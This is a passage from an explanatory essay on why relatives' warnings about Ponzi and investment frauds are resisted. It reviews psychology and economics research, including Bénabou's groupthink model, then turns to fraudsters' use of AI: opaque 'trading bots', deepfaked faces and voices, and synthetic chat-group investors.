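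Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, note that most early studies were too small and relied on self-reports that had no consequences for anyone. Their larger, preregistered experiment found the effect again. The effect was even stronger among bystanders who belonged to neither group, according to *Beyond motivated reasoning*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. This suggests that part of the effect comes from a general rule against criticising other people's groups rather than from wounded pride.

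The effect also appears when people have to give something up to react. *Outgroup criticism motivates hostile retribution* (2022), a conference paper, covers ten experiments with 1,443 people. In five, group members put arguing with an outside critic ahead of finishing their own tasks. In the other five, they paid more to punish an outside critic than an insider who had made the same criticism. If the effect carries over to investments, the governor of Tonga's central bank was sensible to ask people to pass the warning on to their relatives.

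The black sheep effect seems to point the other way. In 1988 José Marques and colleagues reported that people rated a group member who performed badly more harshly than an outsider who performed just as badly. Lewis and Sherman explain that a bad member threatens the group's image, and that the group can protect its image by condemning that member. A congregation might treat a member who publicly calls the minister's investment a fraud as someone who has disgraced the church.

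The evidence for the black sheep effect is weaker than it once seemed. Because earlier studies had been too small, researchers ran six experiments in France and the United States. They found no substantial difference between judgments of deviant insiders and deviant outsiders, with a combined estimate of −0.01 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.07 to 0.06).

Research on moral rebels is closer to the situation of a relative who refuses to join. In *The Rejection of Moral Rebels*, Monin, Sawyer and Marquez (2008) asked participants to make a speech that contradicted their own views. These participants disliked a person who had refused on principle, but uninvolved observers preferred that person over one who had obeyed.

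Minson and Monin's *Do-gooder derogation* (2011) describes another study, in which participants had to choose a burglary suspect from a line-up where the obvious culprit was the only African American. Observers preferred a peer who refused to choose, calling the task "offensive", over a peer who accused the Black suspect. Participants who had already accused him themselves disliked the peer who refused. Their expectation that this peer would dislike them statistically accounted for the rejection, and they rejected the peer less if they first had a chance to affirm their own worth.

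Relatives who have paid into a scheme resemble the participants who made the accusation, and relatives who have not yet paid resemble the observers. A cousin who gives both groups the same warning may seem brave to an aunt who is still deciding and insufferable to an uncle who invested last month. The uncle can reproach himself even if the cousin never criticizes him. The comparison is loose, since the participants had done something shameful and the uncle has only made a bad investment. It fits better if he has also recruited other people.

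People can dislike someone who warns them even when the warner doesn't reproach them. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on people who deliver bad news that is not their fault. In one, a research assistant drew a number to decide whether a participant would win an extra $2 (described in Big Think's *“Shooting the messenger” is a real condition, explain scientists*). Participants who lost found the person who told them less likeable, although the draw was random.

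John and colleagues found that participants disliked the messenger but not bystanders, and that this dislike was distinct from the reaction to hearing something they disagreed with. The dislike came with a suspicion that the messenger had bad motives, and it lessened when the researchers made participants aware that the messenger meant well.

Most of these findings are compatible because the studies compare different people. Studies of intergroup sensitivity compare an insider who criticises with an outsider making the same criticism. Studies of rebels compare someone who refuses with someone who goes along, and studies of messengers compare people who bring bad news with people who bring good news. Listeners can therefore take a warning better from a cousin than from a regulator, and still like that cousin less than one who praises the scheme or keeps quiet.

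The black sheep effect is harder to reconcile, because it also compares insiders with outsiders. Listeners may accept an insider's criticism when it seems to come from loyalty, but condemn an insider's misconduct because it reflects on the whole group. A family would then accept a warning it sees as concern for its savings, but condemn the relative who gives it if the family sees it as an attack on the uncle who introduced the scheme. However, the six later experiments found no black sheep effect, so there may be little to explain.

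The cousin's apparent motive matters throughout. In the model, a family that suspects jealousy will put r lower and a higher, so dislike can turn into disbelief, though it doesn't have to. These experiments mostly measured liking, tolerance and punishment rather than belief. An uncle who is furious with the cousin may still believe the warning and quietly ask for his money back.

Being an insider also depends on which group the listener has in mind. A Tongan in Auckland who refuses to join a scheme is an insider to other Tongans but an outsider to the scheme's investors, particularly if a promoter has taught them to divide people into members and critics. The woman in Tonga swore at Tioly Fatukala for exposing such schemes even though they shared a nationality.

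## Why an attractive belief resists bad news

Economists and psychologists call a belief motivated if people hold it partly because it is pleasant or useful to hold. Someone who expects an investment to pay off their mortgage next spring already enjoys the prospect, and a convincing warning ends that enjoyment at once. A cousin who says the investment is a fraud is also saying that the family's money is gone.

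*Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models how motivated beliefs spread through firms and markets, where people sometimes ignore bad news that all of them can see. Nobody in the model has private information, and members deny the news because accepting it hurts. This differs from an information cascade, in which people copy one another because each has little private information.

### Choosing between hope and dread

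Each member of a group decides whether to take part in a joint project. Taking part costs c, and every member, including those who stay out, later receives

θ[αe + (1 − α)E]

Here e is 1 for a member who takes part and 0 for one who does not, and E is the share of the other members who take part. The project's value, θ, can be negative. The weight α is how much a member's result depends on their own decision, and 1 − α is how much it depends on everyone else's.

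Before deciding, all members receive the same good or bad news about θ. Until the result arrives, they feel pleasure or dread in proportion to what they expect. Bénabou calls the strength of this feeling s. If s is 0.45, looking forward to a gain of 10 is worth 4.5, in addition to the gain itself if it comes.

A member who hears bad news can accept it, stay out and dread whatever losses the others will cause. Or the member can deny it by ignoring it, explaining it away or forgetting it. Denial preserves hope, but the member then incurs c and shares in the failure. That hope is also limited, because people who know that they habitually explain away bad news cannot fully trust their own optimism.

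### How other people's denial makes the truth worse

Suppose the news is bad, so θ is −10, and α is 0.4. A member who accepts the news and stays out still loses 6 if all the others stay in, since −10 × 0.6 = −6, but loses nothing if they all get out. Accepting the news is therefore more painful in a group that denies it.

To see whether this changes anyone's decision, suppose also that good news would have made θ equal to 10, that everyone had put the chance of good news at 80 percent, and that c = 1 and s = 0.45.

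| Member's choice | Others accept the bad news | Others deny it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept it and stay out | 0 | −6 (loss) − 2.7 (dread) = −8.7 |
| Deny it and stay in | −1 (cost) − 4 (loss) + 4.5 (hope) = −0.5 | −1 (cost) − 10 (loss) + 2.7 (hope) = −8.3 |

Someone who normally faces facts would trust their own optimism and look forward to the full 10, so the hope is worth 4.5 to them. A habitual denier knows the optimism may be false and relies on the original odds, which give an expected result of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, so the hope is worth only 2.7.

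The member does best to do what the others do, whether they accept the news or deny it. Both patterns therefore sustain themselves, although each member of the group in denial ends up 8.3 worse off than in the group that faces facts. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion".

With these numbers, if more than half of the others accept the bad news, a member's chance of accepting it is higher than the share who already do, so the group moves towards realism. Below half, the group moves back into denial, so a warner who persuades one member in ten has probably persuaded them only temporarily.

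More alarming news can end denial. If the loss were 15 instead of 10, a member surrounded by deniers would do slightly better by accepting the news (−13.05) than by denying it (−13.75). But Bénabou also finds that if members' fates are closely tied, worse news can drive a realistic group into denial.

This assumes that other people's mistakes do harm. If the project is still worth doing after bad news, as when a losing football team keeps trying, other members' optimism makes the news less bad. One member's denial then reduces the others' need to deny the news too.

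### A Ponzi scheme pulls both ways

Bénabou had companies such as Enron and Lehman Brothers in mind, where one employee's recklessness could cause another to lose their job. In a Ponzi scheme, however, you benefit from other people's recklessness because their investments fund your withdrawal.

Take the earlier example of a scheme with 28 members who each paid in $1,000, and suppose the promoter has $19,200 left and returns deposits on request until the money runs out. If everyone sees the truth on the same day, each gets back about $686 and loses $314. If only one member sees it, that member gets back the full $1,000. The others' denial reduces the loss from seeing the truth, so the model implies that a member who cares only about money has little reason to avoid it. That member also has good reason to say nothing until the $1,000 arrives.

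Suppose the member's brother has also paid in $1,000 and will lose it all when the promoter vanishes. His denial costs him $686 more than if everyone had faced the truth together. If the brother losing a dollar bothers the member more than losing about 46 cents of their own, his denial makes the truth harder for the member to face, and denial becomes contagious again. With three relatives in the scheme, that threshold falls to about 15 cents.

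Family ties matter in the model because they raise 1 − α. Bénabou's formula for members who care about one another's results gives a 1 − α of 0.19 for a family of five where each person puts 80 percent of the weight on their own result and 20 percent on the average of the others'. If they split the weight equally, it is 0.44. With the values of θ and the odds used in the table, a group can sustain both realism and denial only if 1 − α is above 0.4. Only the closer family can therefore become trapped in denial when it could have sustained realism.

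The model leaves out the obvious remedy of calling the brother and trying to talk him out of it. It fits best when a member expects that to fail, perhaps because the brother has already quarrelled with everyone who tried.

The influence can be one-sided. Bénabou shows that people tend to adopt the attitude of whoever can hurt them most by being wrong. If a father controls the family's savings, his denial can hurt his wife and children far more than theirs can hurt him. They may share his faith in the scheme even if he never demands it, and someone who tries to warn the children first is likely to fail.

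### Wanting dissent until it arrives

Suppose s is 2, so that hope matters more to members than the result itself. This is an extreme value, but Bénabou notes that s rises with the length of the wait, and an investor may spend years picturing retirement.

A group that accepts bad news gets 0, while a group that denies it pays 1, loses 10 and enjoys hope worth 2 × 6 = 12, for a total of 1. Everyone is happier not knowing, so a member who insists on the truth makes everyone worse off, and they feel it immediately. Bénabou calls this "the curse of Cassandra", after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

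Before the news came, the same people would have chosen against denial. A group that always denies bad news cannot trust good news either, so when the project is sound, its members expect 6 instead of 10 and lose 8 in enjoyment. Good news comes 80 percent of the time, and denial gains them only 1 when the news is bad, so the habit leaves them worse off by 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 1 = 6.2 on average. They would gain by agreeing in advance to protect dissenters, but once bad news came, they would want to silence the first one who spoke up. Bénabou sees devil's advocates, free speech guarantees and legal protection for whistleblowers as ways of making such a promise hard to break.

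Once members have sunk their money, a warning can no longer save it and only spoils their remaining hope, so they will refuse to listen even at ordinary values of s. In a fraud, a warning is usually still useful because members can stop paying in, but someone who has already handed over everything may not see it that way.

### Do people discount bad news?

The model depends on people being able to bias their beliefs towards what they hope is true, and early experiments suggested that they can. Eil and Rao, and separately Möbius and colleagues, gave participants several rounds of objective but inconclusive information about how they had ranked in an IQ test. According to Bénabou's summary, participants adjusted their estimates too little after bad news and by closer to the correct amount after good news. Some paid to avoid learning their exact rank. When the experimenters assigned ranks at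 random, so that a low rank did not reflect on the participant, the bias disappeared.

A warning about an investment is partly about the listener's judgment but mainly about money, and the later evidence that people resist bad news about money is weaker. In an experiment in London and Berlin, Barron (2021), in *Belief updating*, had participants guess which of two urns a computer was drawing balls from. Some stood to win £10 if it was one urn and 10 pence if it was the other. They responded to good and bad news about equally, and on average came close to following Bayes's rule. Coutts compared news about participants' own abilities, news about money and news that meant nothing to them, and found no difference between the three.

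Thaler (2020), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, tested whether people trust good news more than bad news on subjects such as cancer survival and infant mortality. Thaler found no such tendency among more than 1,500 participants, and could rule out a bias even a third as large as the one people show about politics or their own performance. The question is still open, since Kozakiewicz (2024), in *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, reports a strong difference between responses to good and bad feedback.

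Some of the disagreement may come from differences in the evidence participants received. In Barron's experiment, a red ball had only one possible interpretation. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, gave participants two possible explanations for each draw. A computer picked one of two carts, each holding an urn X and an urn Y with different mixtures of balls. The same ball could be evidence for urn X if it came from one cart and for urn Y if it came from the other. In half of the tasks, participants earned more if the urn was X.

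The extra money raised participants' belief in urn X by only 1.7 percentage points on average. More than 60 percent of participants weighed both carts, and their belief barely moved. About 17 percent picked whichever cart best explained the ball and ignored the other, and their belief rose by 8.4 points. The estimated size of this second group was about a third of participants with a different statistical method.

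Investors often have to choose between explanations too. When BG Wealth's members could not withdraw their money, either fraud or the "regulatory audit" that the operators described could explain it. A member who settles on one explanation can more easily choose the pleasant one.

Qiao also reviews Drobner's finding that people were optimistic when they did not expect to learn the answer soon, and neutral when they did. Engelmann and colleagues found wishful thinking about possible losses but not about possible gains, and more of it when the evidence was ambiguous. In a young Ponzi scheme, investors could lose money, the evidence is ambiguous and the outcome is far off, so these experiments give more reason to expect bias there than Barron's does.

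The bias would still be modest. In the earlier example, one warning should have raised a listener's estimate of the chance of fraud from 5 to 17 percent, and an 8-point shift would cancel about two-thirds of that increase. The same shift would matter little if a warning had made fraud almost certain. So the flat denials that families describe on Reddit need a further explanation, such as trust in the scammer or distrust of the person giving the warning.

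Motivated belief may also affect what people remember and how they count evidence. Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, found that people recall good and bad feedback unequally, and that paying them for accuracy reduces the bias. Bolte and Fan, also in Qiao's review, showed participants identical reports about their own ability and found that they more readily treated the reports as independent when the reports were flattering. A family that counts twenty relatives' happy testimonials separately may be making the same mistake, though in that experiment the mistake was too small to significantly distort participants' final beliefs.

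### Pairs who share a hope

Groups may add a bias that individuals lack. In *Social Exchange of Motivated Beliefs*, Oprea and Yuksel (2021) gave students an IQ test and paired each with someone in the same half of the ranking. Each student moved a slider to show how likely they thought they were to be in the top half, and earned more on average by answering honestly. After 45 seconds, each could also see their partner's slider moving. Because partners were in the same half, both had reason to hope for the same answer.

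Students who saw a more optimistic partner raised their own estimates, but those who saw a more pessimistic partner did not lower theirs. If a student at 40 percent moves halfway towards a partner who stays at 80, their average rises from 60 to 70 percent, although neither has learned anything about the test except what the other believes. The students had started out overconfident, and the exchange made them more so, particularly those in the bottom half. Estimates did not drift upward among students who could not see a partner's estimate, or among pairs who exchanged beliefs about a random event.

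After another 45 seconds, both partners saw a test result they knew was right 75 percent of the time. They weighed good and bad results equally and correctly, and average beliefs moved back towards those of students who had never seen a partner. Some effect persisted among the students whose partners had influenced them most.

Oprea and Yuksel suggest that the difference arises because the students did not know how well their partners could judge, so they could decide that the optimists were well informed and the pessimists were not. They could not do this with a test whose accuracy they knew. If families behave similarly, relatives who doubt a scheme will influence the hopeful ones less than the hopeful ones influence them. A regulator's notice might correct this drift toward optimism, but only among members who accept that the regulator is usually right, and promoters work hard to prevent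 that. The experiment lasted three minutes and involved no savings, so it shows that such a drift can occur but not how large it would be in a congregation.

### Money paid in, relatives recruited, commissions earned

In a version of the model for asset markets, Bénabou shows that people who have invested more are more likely to carry on despite bad news, because they have more to gain from hope.

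Suppose that looking forward to a sum of money is worth a tenth as much as having it, and that members who explain away a warning still think there is an even chance of getting their money. The hope is then worth 0.1 × 0.5 × $500 = $25 to a member with $500 in the scheme, and $1,000 to a member with $20,000 in it. If the promoter asked both for another $500, the first would refuse and the second would pay. This resembles the sunk cost fallacy, in which people continue because of what they have already spent, except that in the model the past payment matters because the member still hopes to recover it. Telling members that their money is gone therefore does little good if they haven't accepted that it is.

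Employees of failed companies have behaved similarly. Bénabou notes that Enron's staff held an average of 58 percent of their pension savings in the company's shares and could have sold at almost any time, but most never did. He also cites work by Cheng and colleagues, which found that managers who turned mortgages into securities before the 2008 crash were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. People who were only pretending to believe would probably have protected their own money. The managers may have believed what suited them, or may have spent too much time with colleagues who agreed.

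Members who recruit relatives have another reason to avoid looking at the evidence. Jen McAdam, who had recruited friends and family into OneCoin, had to accept that she had lost her own money and had helped to defraud them. The number of victims may also matter. In an appendix to his article, Bénabou describes people who suffer at the thought of others' distress. They help if they can remove a good part of it, but are better off putting it out of mind if there are too many victims. Experiments on charitable giving by Paul Slovic and others show a similar numbing as the number of people in need rises. A recruiter with two recruits, the median in WinCapita, might ring them both the same evening, but one with 120, most of whom had already paid, could undo very little of the harm.

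Commissions give recruiters a reason to keep selling, whatever they believe. In the model, commissions also let a recruiter profit from other people's denial, which should make it easier for the recruiter to see the truth privately and keep quiet about it. Guilt and the fear of having to repay relatives have the opposite effect, and the experiments described here do not test which effect is stronger. How recruiters use their own money is some evidence of what they believe. McAdam spent the cash part of her commission on more OneCoin, which she would not have done if she had known it was worthless. A promoter who advertises large withdrawals and keeps little in the scheme may be cynical or just lucky.

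### When Prophecy Fails

The best-known account of people clinging to a disproved belief is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials had told her a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The three psychologists and their paid observers posed as believers to join the group.

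No saucers came. Early that morning Martin received a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that the flood would not happen. According to the book, followers who had earlier avoided publicity now eagerly sought it. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that contradict each other or one's own behaviour. He argued that people who had given up jobs or possessions for the prophecy could not bear to think it false, and reassured themselves by converting others. If he was right, proving to a family that they had fallen for a fraud would make them recruit harder.

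Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's central claims are false and that the psychologists knew it. The group had sought converts well before December. Charles Laughead, a doctor and leading member, had issued press releases about the flood and lost his post at a university health centre after trying to convert student patients. After the prophecy failed, Martin recanted, the group dissolved and the recruiting stopped.

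Kelly also found that the researchers had interfered with the group they were studying. They fabricated psychic messages, and Riecken, who posed as a spiritual authority in the group, later admitted that he had "precipitated" its climactic events. Even if the book had described those events accurately, they would be poor evidence of how believers behave when left alone. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, Kelly also drew on periodicals of the time and on the members' later lives.

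Other groups with failed prophecies mostly did not behave as Festinger predicted either. In the studies that Kelly reviews, a Pentecostal group did not start recruiting after its predicted apocalypse failed to arrive, a Baha'i group lost members and conviction, and Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after failed predictions. Some scholars of religion still hold that many movements survive such failures. Kelly replies that surviving movements are easier to find and study than those that vanish, and that two of the five groups counted as survivors in one influential review had disintegrated immediately. Stories of dismissed warnings are subject to a similar selection bias.

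The laboratory evidence for dissonance has also weakened. In a standard experiment, students write an essay arguing against their own opinion. In theory, those who feel they chose to write it should shift their opinion towards the essay more than those who had no choice, because they cannot blame the experimenter. Vaidis and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants and found no significant difference between the two groups. But both groups ended up closer to the position they argued for than participants who wrote about a neutral topic.

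So arguing for a position does seem to change what people think, even if dissonance is not the reason. They may persuade themselves by thinking of good arguments. A recruiter who has pitched a scheme to a dozen relatives has had more practice at this than a student in an experiment, which may help explain why recruiters are hard to convince.

The frauds described earlier fit the corrected history better than the original. The founder's flight did not convince several WinCapita members, but Kelly's account and the promoter who said "It is over" after Professor Beard's farewell suggest that a clear failure ends many people's belief. Their wider outlook often survives. Some of Martin's followers had explored similar teachings before they met her and still believed in flying saucers and spiritual messages after they left. Similarly, at least one Tongan promoter was recommending Swift Wave Global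 within weeks of BG Wealth's collapse. Relatives who had been right about BG Wealth then had to make their case again about a platform that had not yet failed.

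## What AI adds to the deception

WinCapita and Madoff's fund kept running despite accurate warnings, without any help from AI. More recent fraudsters have used AI to explain impossible returns, imitate people their victims trust and fill chat groups with invented investors. The spread of convincing fakes has also helped them in a way they did not plan, by making a relative's claim that "this is AI" easier to dismiss.

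### A trading robot nobody can inspect

Mirror Trading International (MTI) was a South African company that took deposits in bitcoin and said a software bot used them to trade currencies. It advertised returns of up to 10 percent a month and paid members for recruiting. In August 2020 South Africa's Financial Sector Conduct Authority warned that MTI had no licence and advised clients to ask for their money back. Withdrawals failed about four months later, and the founder, Johann Steynberg, left for Brazil. Clients who acted on the warning at once probably had time to withdraw their money.

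The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, an American regulator, sued MTI and Steynberg in 2022. It said they had taken at least 29,421 bitcoin, worth more than $1.7 billion, from people around the world, including about 23,000 Americans, and had misappropriated all of it. In 2023 an American court ordered Steynberg to pay $1.7 billion in restitution and an equal penalty.

A relative who asked an MTI member where the profits came from would have been told about the bot, which neither of them could examine. Markopolos could compare the trades Madoff claimed with the size of the options market. A promoter who says only that a proprietary AI picks the trades gives critics no trades to check this way.

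Backward Hat Capital, an Indiana firm, allegedly promised investors an "AI-driven" currency strategy that always returned at least 6 percent a month, which compounds to about 101 percent a year. The SEC says the firm's funds did little or no currency trading. The firm had raised money from more than 2,000 investors since 2022, about $560 million according to the SEC and more than $600 million according to prosecutors. Gioino (2026), in *'Let's do 9.91'*, reports that federal agents arrested its two founders on 18 November 2026.

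Prosecutors allege that an employee texted the chief executive, Phillip Williams, each month to ask what return to post. In May the employee suggested 10.01 percent. Williams asked for the previous month's figure, which was 9.51, and replied, "Let's do 9.91 bumped it up a bit." No court has ruled on the charges.

Backward Hat had an audit for any member who doubted the AI and demanded one. The "Independent Financial Audit" it gave investors stated that one fund held $246 million on 31 July 2025, but according to the SEC, the fund's bank account held $1.00 that day. The SEC says the report's writer ran a training and consulting firm in Denver, was not an accountant and had received about $2.5 million of investors' money. A relative could have exposed the audit by looking up the auditor, without understanding AI or currencies.

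Personal trust mattered here too. Stone (2026) notes in *Backward Hat Capital* that some investors had been Williams's clients when he was an investment adviser, and that others came through a network of promoters. Investors were already waiting for withdrawals in the summer of 2026, and Williams blamed the delays on new international requirements and, later, on an outside identity checker. The firm kept accepting deposits. About $350 million, nearly two-thirds of the SEC's total, arrived between October 2025 and October 2026.

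It is hard to say how much of this money the word "AI" attracted. WinCapita drew in thousands of people without it. The claim that an investment uses AI is also older than today's chatbots. The SEC (2024) alleged that from 2018 to 2019 Brian Sewell, who taught an online cryptocurrency course, urged hundreds of his students to invest in a hedge fund that would use AI. Fifteen of them lost $1.2 million in total, an average of $80,000 each. If the SEC found all the investors, most of the students who heard the pitch turned it down.

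One experiment has measured the effect of a related use of AI, improving scam advertisements. *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024), a report by the Ontario Securities Commission, a Canadian regulator, describes how participants divided a hypothetical sum among investment offers on a simulated social media site. Some of the offers were scams. People who saw scams that the researchers had improved with common AI tools invested 22 percent more in them than people who saw the conventional versions. The money was imaginary and no relative had recommended the schemes, so the figure may be quite different in a family.

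### A familiar face and voice

In August 2025 Los Angeles television stations reported on a 66-year-old woman who believed she was in a relationship with Steve Burton, an actor in the soap opera *General Hospital*. A fraudster had courted her online and sent her a video that used the actor's face and voice to address her by name. She sent more than $81,000 and sold her home. When her daughter told her the video was AI, the mother answered that she watched the actor on television all the time and knew his face and voice.

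This was a reasonable argument until recently. Suppose the mother starts out thinking the man is equally likely to be the actor or an impostor, and that the real actor would send such a video half the time. When only one impostor in a hundred could have made one, the video favoured the actor by 50 to 1 and would have made her 98 percent sure it was him. If her daughter then gave a warning with a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of an impostor, the mother would still have been 93 percent sure.

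Suppose that half of all impostors can make the video. The video is then no evidence either way, and the same warning should reduce the mother's confidence from 50 to 20 percent. The daughter's warning is as strong as before, but the two women disagree about how much the video proves. To persuade her mother, the daughter has to convince her that a stranger could have made it, a claim about technology that the mother may have no way to judge.

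The mother's long familiarity with the actor made things worse, because it made her confident in her ability to recognise the actor, which no longer helps. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found that listeners comparing pairs of recordings judged a cloned voice to be the same person as the original about 80 percent of the time. When asked whether a voice was real or AI-generated, listeners correctly identified AI voices only about 60 percent of the time.

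Fabricated colleagues can also overcome an existing suspicion. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing but set those doubts aside after a video call in which the financial officer and several colleagues seemed to take part. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million), and learned of the fraud only after checking with head office.

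Hong Kong police said that everyone else on the call was fake. They believed the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance from existing videos. The figures on screen asked the employee for an introduction, gave instructions and ended the meeting abruptly, so there was hardly any conversation. Rather like Asch's subjects, the employee had a private doubt that several apparent colleagues did not share. But the apparent presence of a senior manager may have been persuasive enough on its own, and one case cannot separate the effect of authority from that of the group.

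Criminals have managed similar deceptions without AI. From 2015 a gang in France posed as the defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, and asked wealthy people for money to ransom hostages. On video calls one of them wore a silicone mask of the minister and sat in a dimly lit copy of his office. They took about €55 million. Most frauds of this kind need no video. The FBI recorded $2.9 billion in American losses in 2023 from fraudulent business emails, in which criminals typically pose as a manager or a supplier.

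The mask gang had to build a set, find an actor and choose targets rich enough to justify the effort. AI tools have made a similar performance cheap enough to use on a retired woman in Los Angeles. This follows from how the tools work and what they cost. It is much less certain that video convinces people who would have doubted messages and photographs, because nobody records the frauds that relatives stopped. In the Reddit posts about older victims, most people in romance scams resisted their families' warnings, and many romance fraudsters have succeeded with stolen photographs.

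### Fellow investors who do not exist

A relative's warning competes with what the rest of the group says. Some of that group may be synthetic peers, apparent members who are invented or run by software. In several recent cases against investment chat groups, however, some members may have been shills rather than software, meaning people the organisers employ to pose as satisfied customers.

The SEC's *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2025) concerns four investment clubs on WhatsApp and three trading platforms, including Morocoin. The clubs recruited through social media, sometimes with deepfake videos of prominent financiers. Each had a "professor" who commented on the economy and an "assistant" who dealt with members day to day. Both sent trading tips and claimed, falsely according to the SEC, that the tips came from AI. The clubs then steered members to the platforms and to new digital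 coins issued by companies that did not exist. One investor put in $50,000 and believed it had become about $300,000.

A cautious person might have joined two clubs to compare their advice. The professors and assistants at AI Wealth and Lane Wealth, two of the four clubs, recommended Morocoin. According to corporate records, one person in Beijing had paid to register both clubs, so the second opinion would have come from the same source as the first.

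Some club members posted screenshots of winning trades and praised the tips. The SEC says at least some of these screenshots "appear to have been posted by scheme participants". Others may have come from real members who believed the profits on their screens, and the complaint does not attribute the posts to software. The Record's *SEC sues crypto firms for defrauding investors out of $14 million* goes beyond the SEC's allegations by describing the people who posted screenshots as fictitious members and the tips as AI-generated.

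The later cases are similar.

| Case | What members heard about AI | Who else was in the chats, according to the SEC | Alleged losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocoin and others (December 2025) | AI produced the trading tips | A professor, an assistant and some posters working for the scheme | At least $14 million |
| Cryptoaiml (September 2026) | AI signals were 98 percent accurate | Impersonated executives, and apparent investors who boasted of gains | $12.5 million |
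| TSAI Pro (September 2026) | Customers could rent AI trading bots | Boosters on WhatsApp | More than $2.5 million |
| Eight Colorado entities (November 2026) | AI does not feature in the reported allegations | Advisers believed to be fictitious | At least $37 million |

Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) covers the two September lawsuits. At Cryptoaiml, according to the SEC, people "purporting to be fellow investors" encouraged others to put money in. That wording could equally describe chatbots or paid staff with several phones.

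The organisers of Cryptoaiml also borrowed real identities. Romero recounts that one of them posed as the president of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, in a group called "Citadel AI Community", and copied the president's biography from the company's website. BG Wealth's professor was invented, but a sceptical relative who searched for this man online would have found a real executive with exactly the career described, and would have had to call Citadel Securities to discover the impersonation.

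The case with the largest losses involves AI the least. *SEC sues eight fake advisor firms over $37m rotating crypto scheme* (Romero, 2026) describes four pairs of companies, each a supposed adviser and a supposed trading platform. The advisers began with tips on ordinary American shares, which investors bought in their own brokerage accounts, and only later steered the investors to the platform. Each pair lasted about six months before another replaced it, so a warning that named one pair would have been useless against the next.

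More than 1,500 people lost money in that scheme, an average of about $25,000 each. Two of the three victims the SEC describes individually had borrowed from their families. Their relatives had a chance to ask what the money was for, and some may have asked and been given a convincing or false answer. *Fake Crypto Trading Platforms Took $37M, SEC Says* (Stone, 2026) reports that when people in the chats grew suspicious, they were shown paperwork, some of it forged and some of it real filings that proved nothing.

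The clearest claim that software played the group members comes from Check Point, a cybersecurity company that investigated an operation called OPCOPRO. It found that AI-generated "experts" and peers simulated a trading community for weeks before anyone asked the target for money or personal details. SC Media's *AI leveraged for Truman Show-esque investment fraud* reports that each group contained nearly 90 members with AI-generated personas who reacted happily to successful trades. These accounts all rest on the investigation by Check Point, which sells protection against such attacks, but its description is much more specific than the SEC's.

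Judging by Asch's experiments, a fraudster needs far fewer than 90 invented members to exert pressure. The advantage of software is that it saves labour. If 90 personas each post five short messages a day, the organisers have to produce 450 messages daily for every group. At a minute each, typing them would take seven and a half hours, but a language model can write them for very little money. A fraud ring could then give each victim a private group in which everybody else is fake.

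Such a group would have no other honest member to raise a doubt, and a victim who raised one would have no one else to persuade. In the Morocoin case, which had several real members, The Record found that some of them warned others on social media. Public posts can reach people who are thinking of joining, but a member who trusts the group may never look for them.

*Children conform, adults resist* (2018) is an early test of whether people yield to a group of machines. Anna-Lisa Vollmer, Robin Read and colleagues repeated Asch's line task with three small humanoid robots in place of the actors. Adults gave in to a group of people but not to the robots. Children aged seven to nine followed the robots, and about three-quarters of their wrong answers matched the robots' answer.

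Chatbots seem to have more influence than those robots did, at least on questions of opinion. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Tianqi Song, Yugin Tan and colleagues (2024) had people discuss social issues with either one AI agent or several, dividing the same content among the speakers. Participants who faced several agents felt more social pressure and moved further towards the agents' position. Since they had heard no additional argument, this looks like the mistake of treating twenty endorsements from one dashboard as twenty pieces of evidence.

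Those participants knew they were talking to machines, whereas a victim in a chat group does not. If knowing weakened the effect, a fraudster would get a stronger one. But it is easier to change people's opinions on social issues than to get them to hand over their savings, and the agents had only one conversation with each participant. The experiment supports the idea that several artificial voices exert more pressure than one, but it gives little indication of how much more money a fraudster could take by using them.

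Other evidence suggests that people often fail to notice artificial members. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum for about four months, until early 2025, without telling its users. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some under invented identities such as a trauma counsellor. The forum's moderators objected when they found out, and the researchers decided not to publish. Their draft reported that the comments changed people's minds several times as often as human comments did, but that figure never went through peer review. The accounts also argued individually instead of posing as a crowd.

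*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in 2026 by Daniel Thilo Schroeder, Meeyoung Cha and colleagues, describes groups of AI agents that keep stable identities and memories, enter existing communities, coordinate with one another and adjust to the responses they get. Such a swarm could create the appearance that many independent people agree. The article is a forecast with policy proposals, and it does not measure the effect on anyone's beliefs. It focuses on politics, but the skills it describes are general. Chatbots can talk some people out of false beliefs, and the same fluency would help a swarm spread them.

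Almost all of this evidence concerns strangers. Synthetic peers probably matter most when a real cousin has introduced the new member, as in BG Wealth, and that member then looks for other opinions.

### What the warning "this is AI" is worth

The daughter in Los Angeles was right about the video, but people who make such judgments are often wrong. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants. On average, people told real from fake correctly 55.5 percent of the time, and the margin of error included 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing. They did a little better with video, at 57.3 percent, and with sound, at 62.1 percent. The fakes in those papers date from 2024 or earlier, and the tools have improved since, so people may do worse now.

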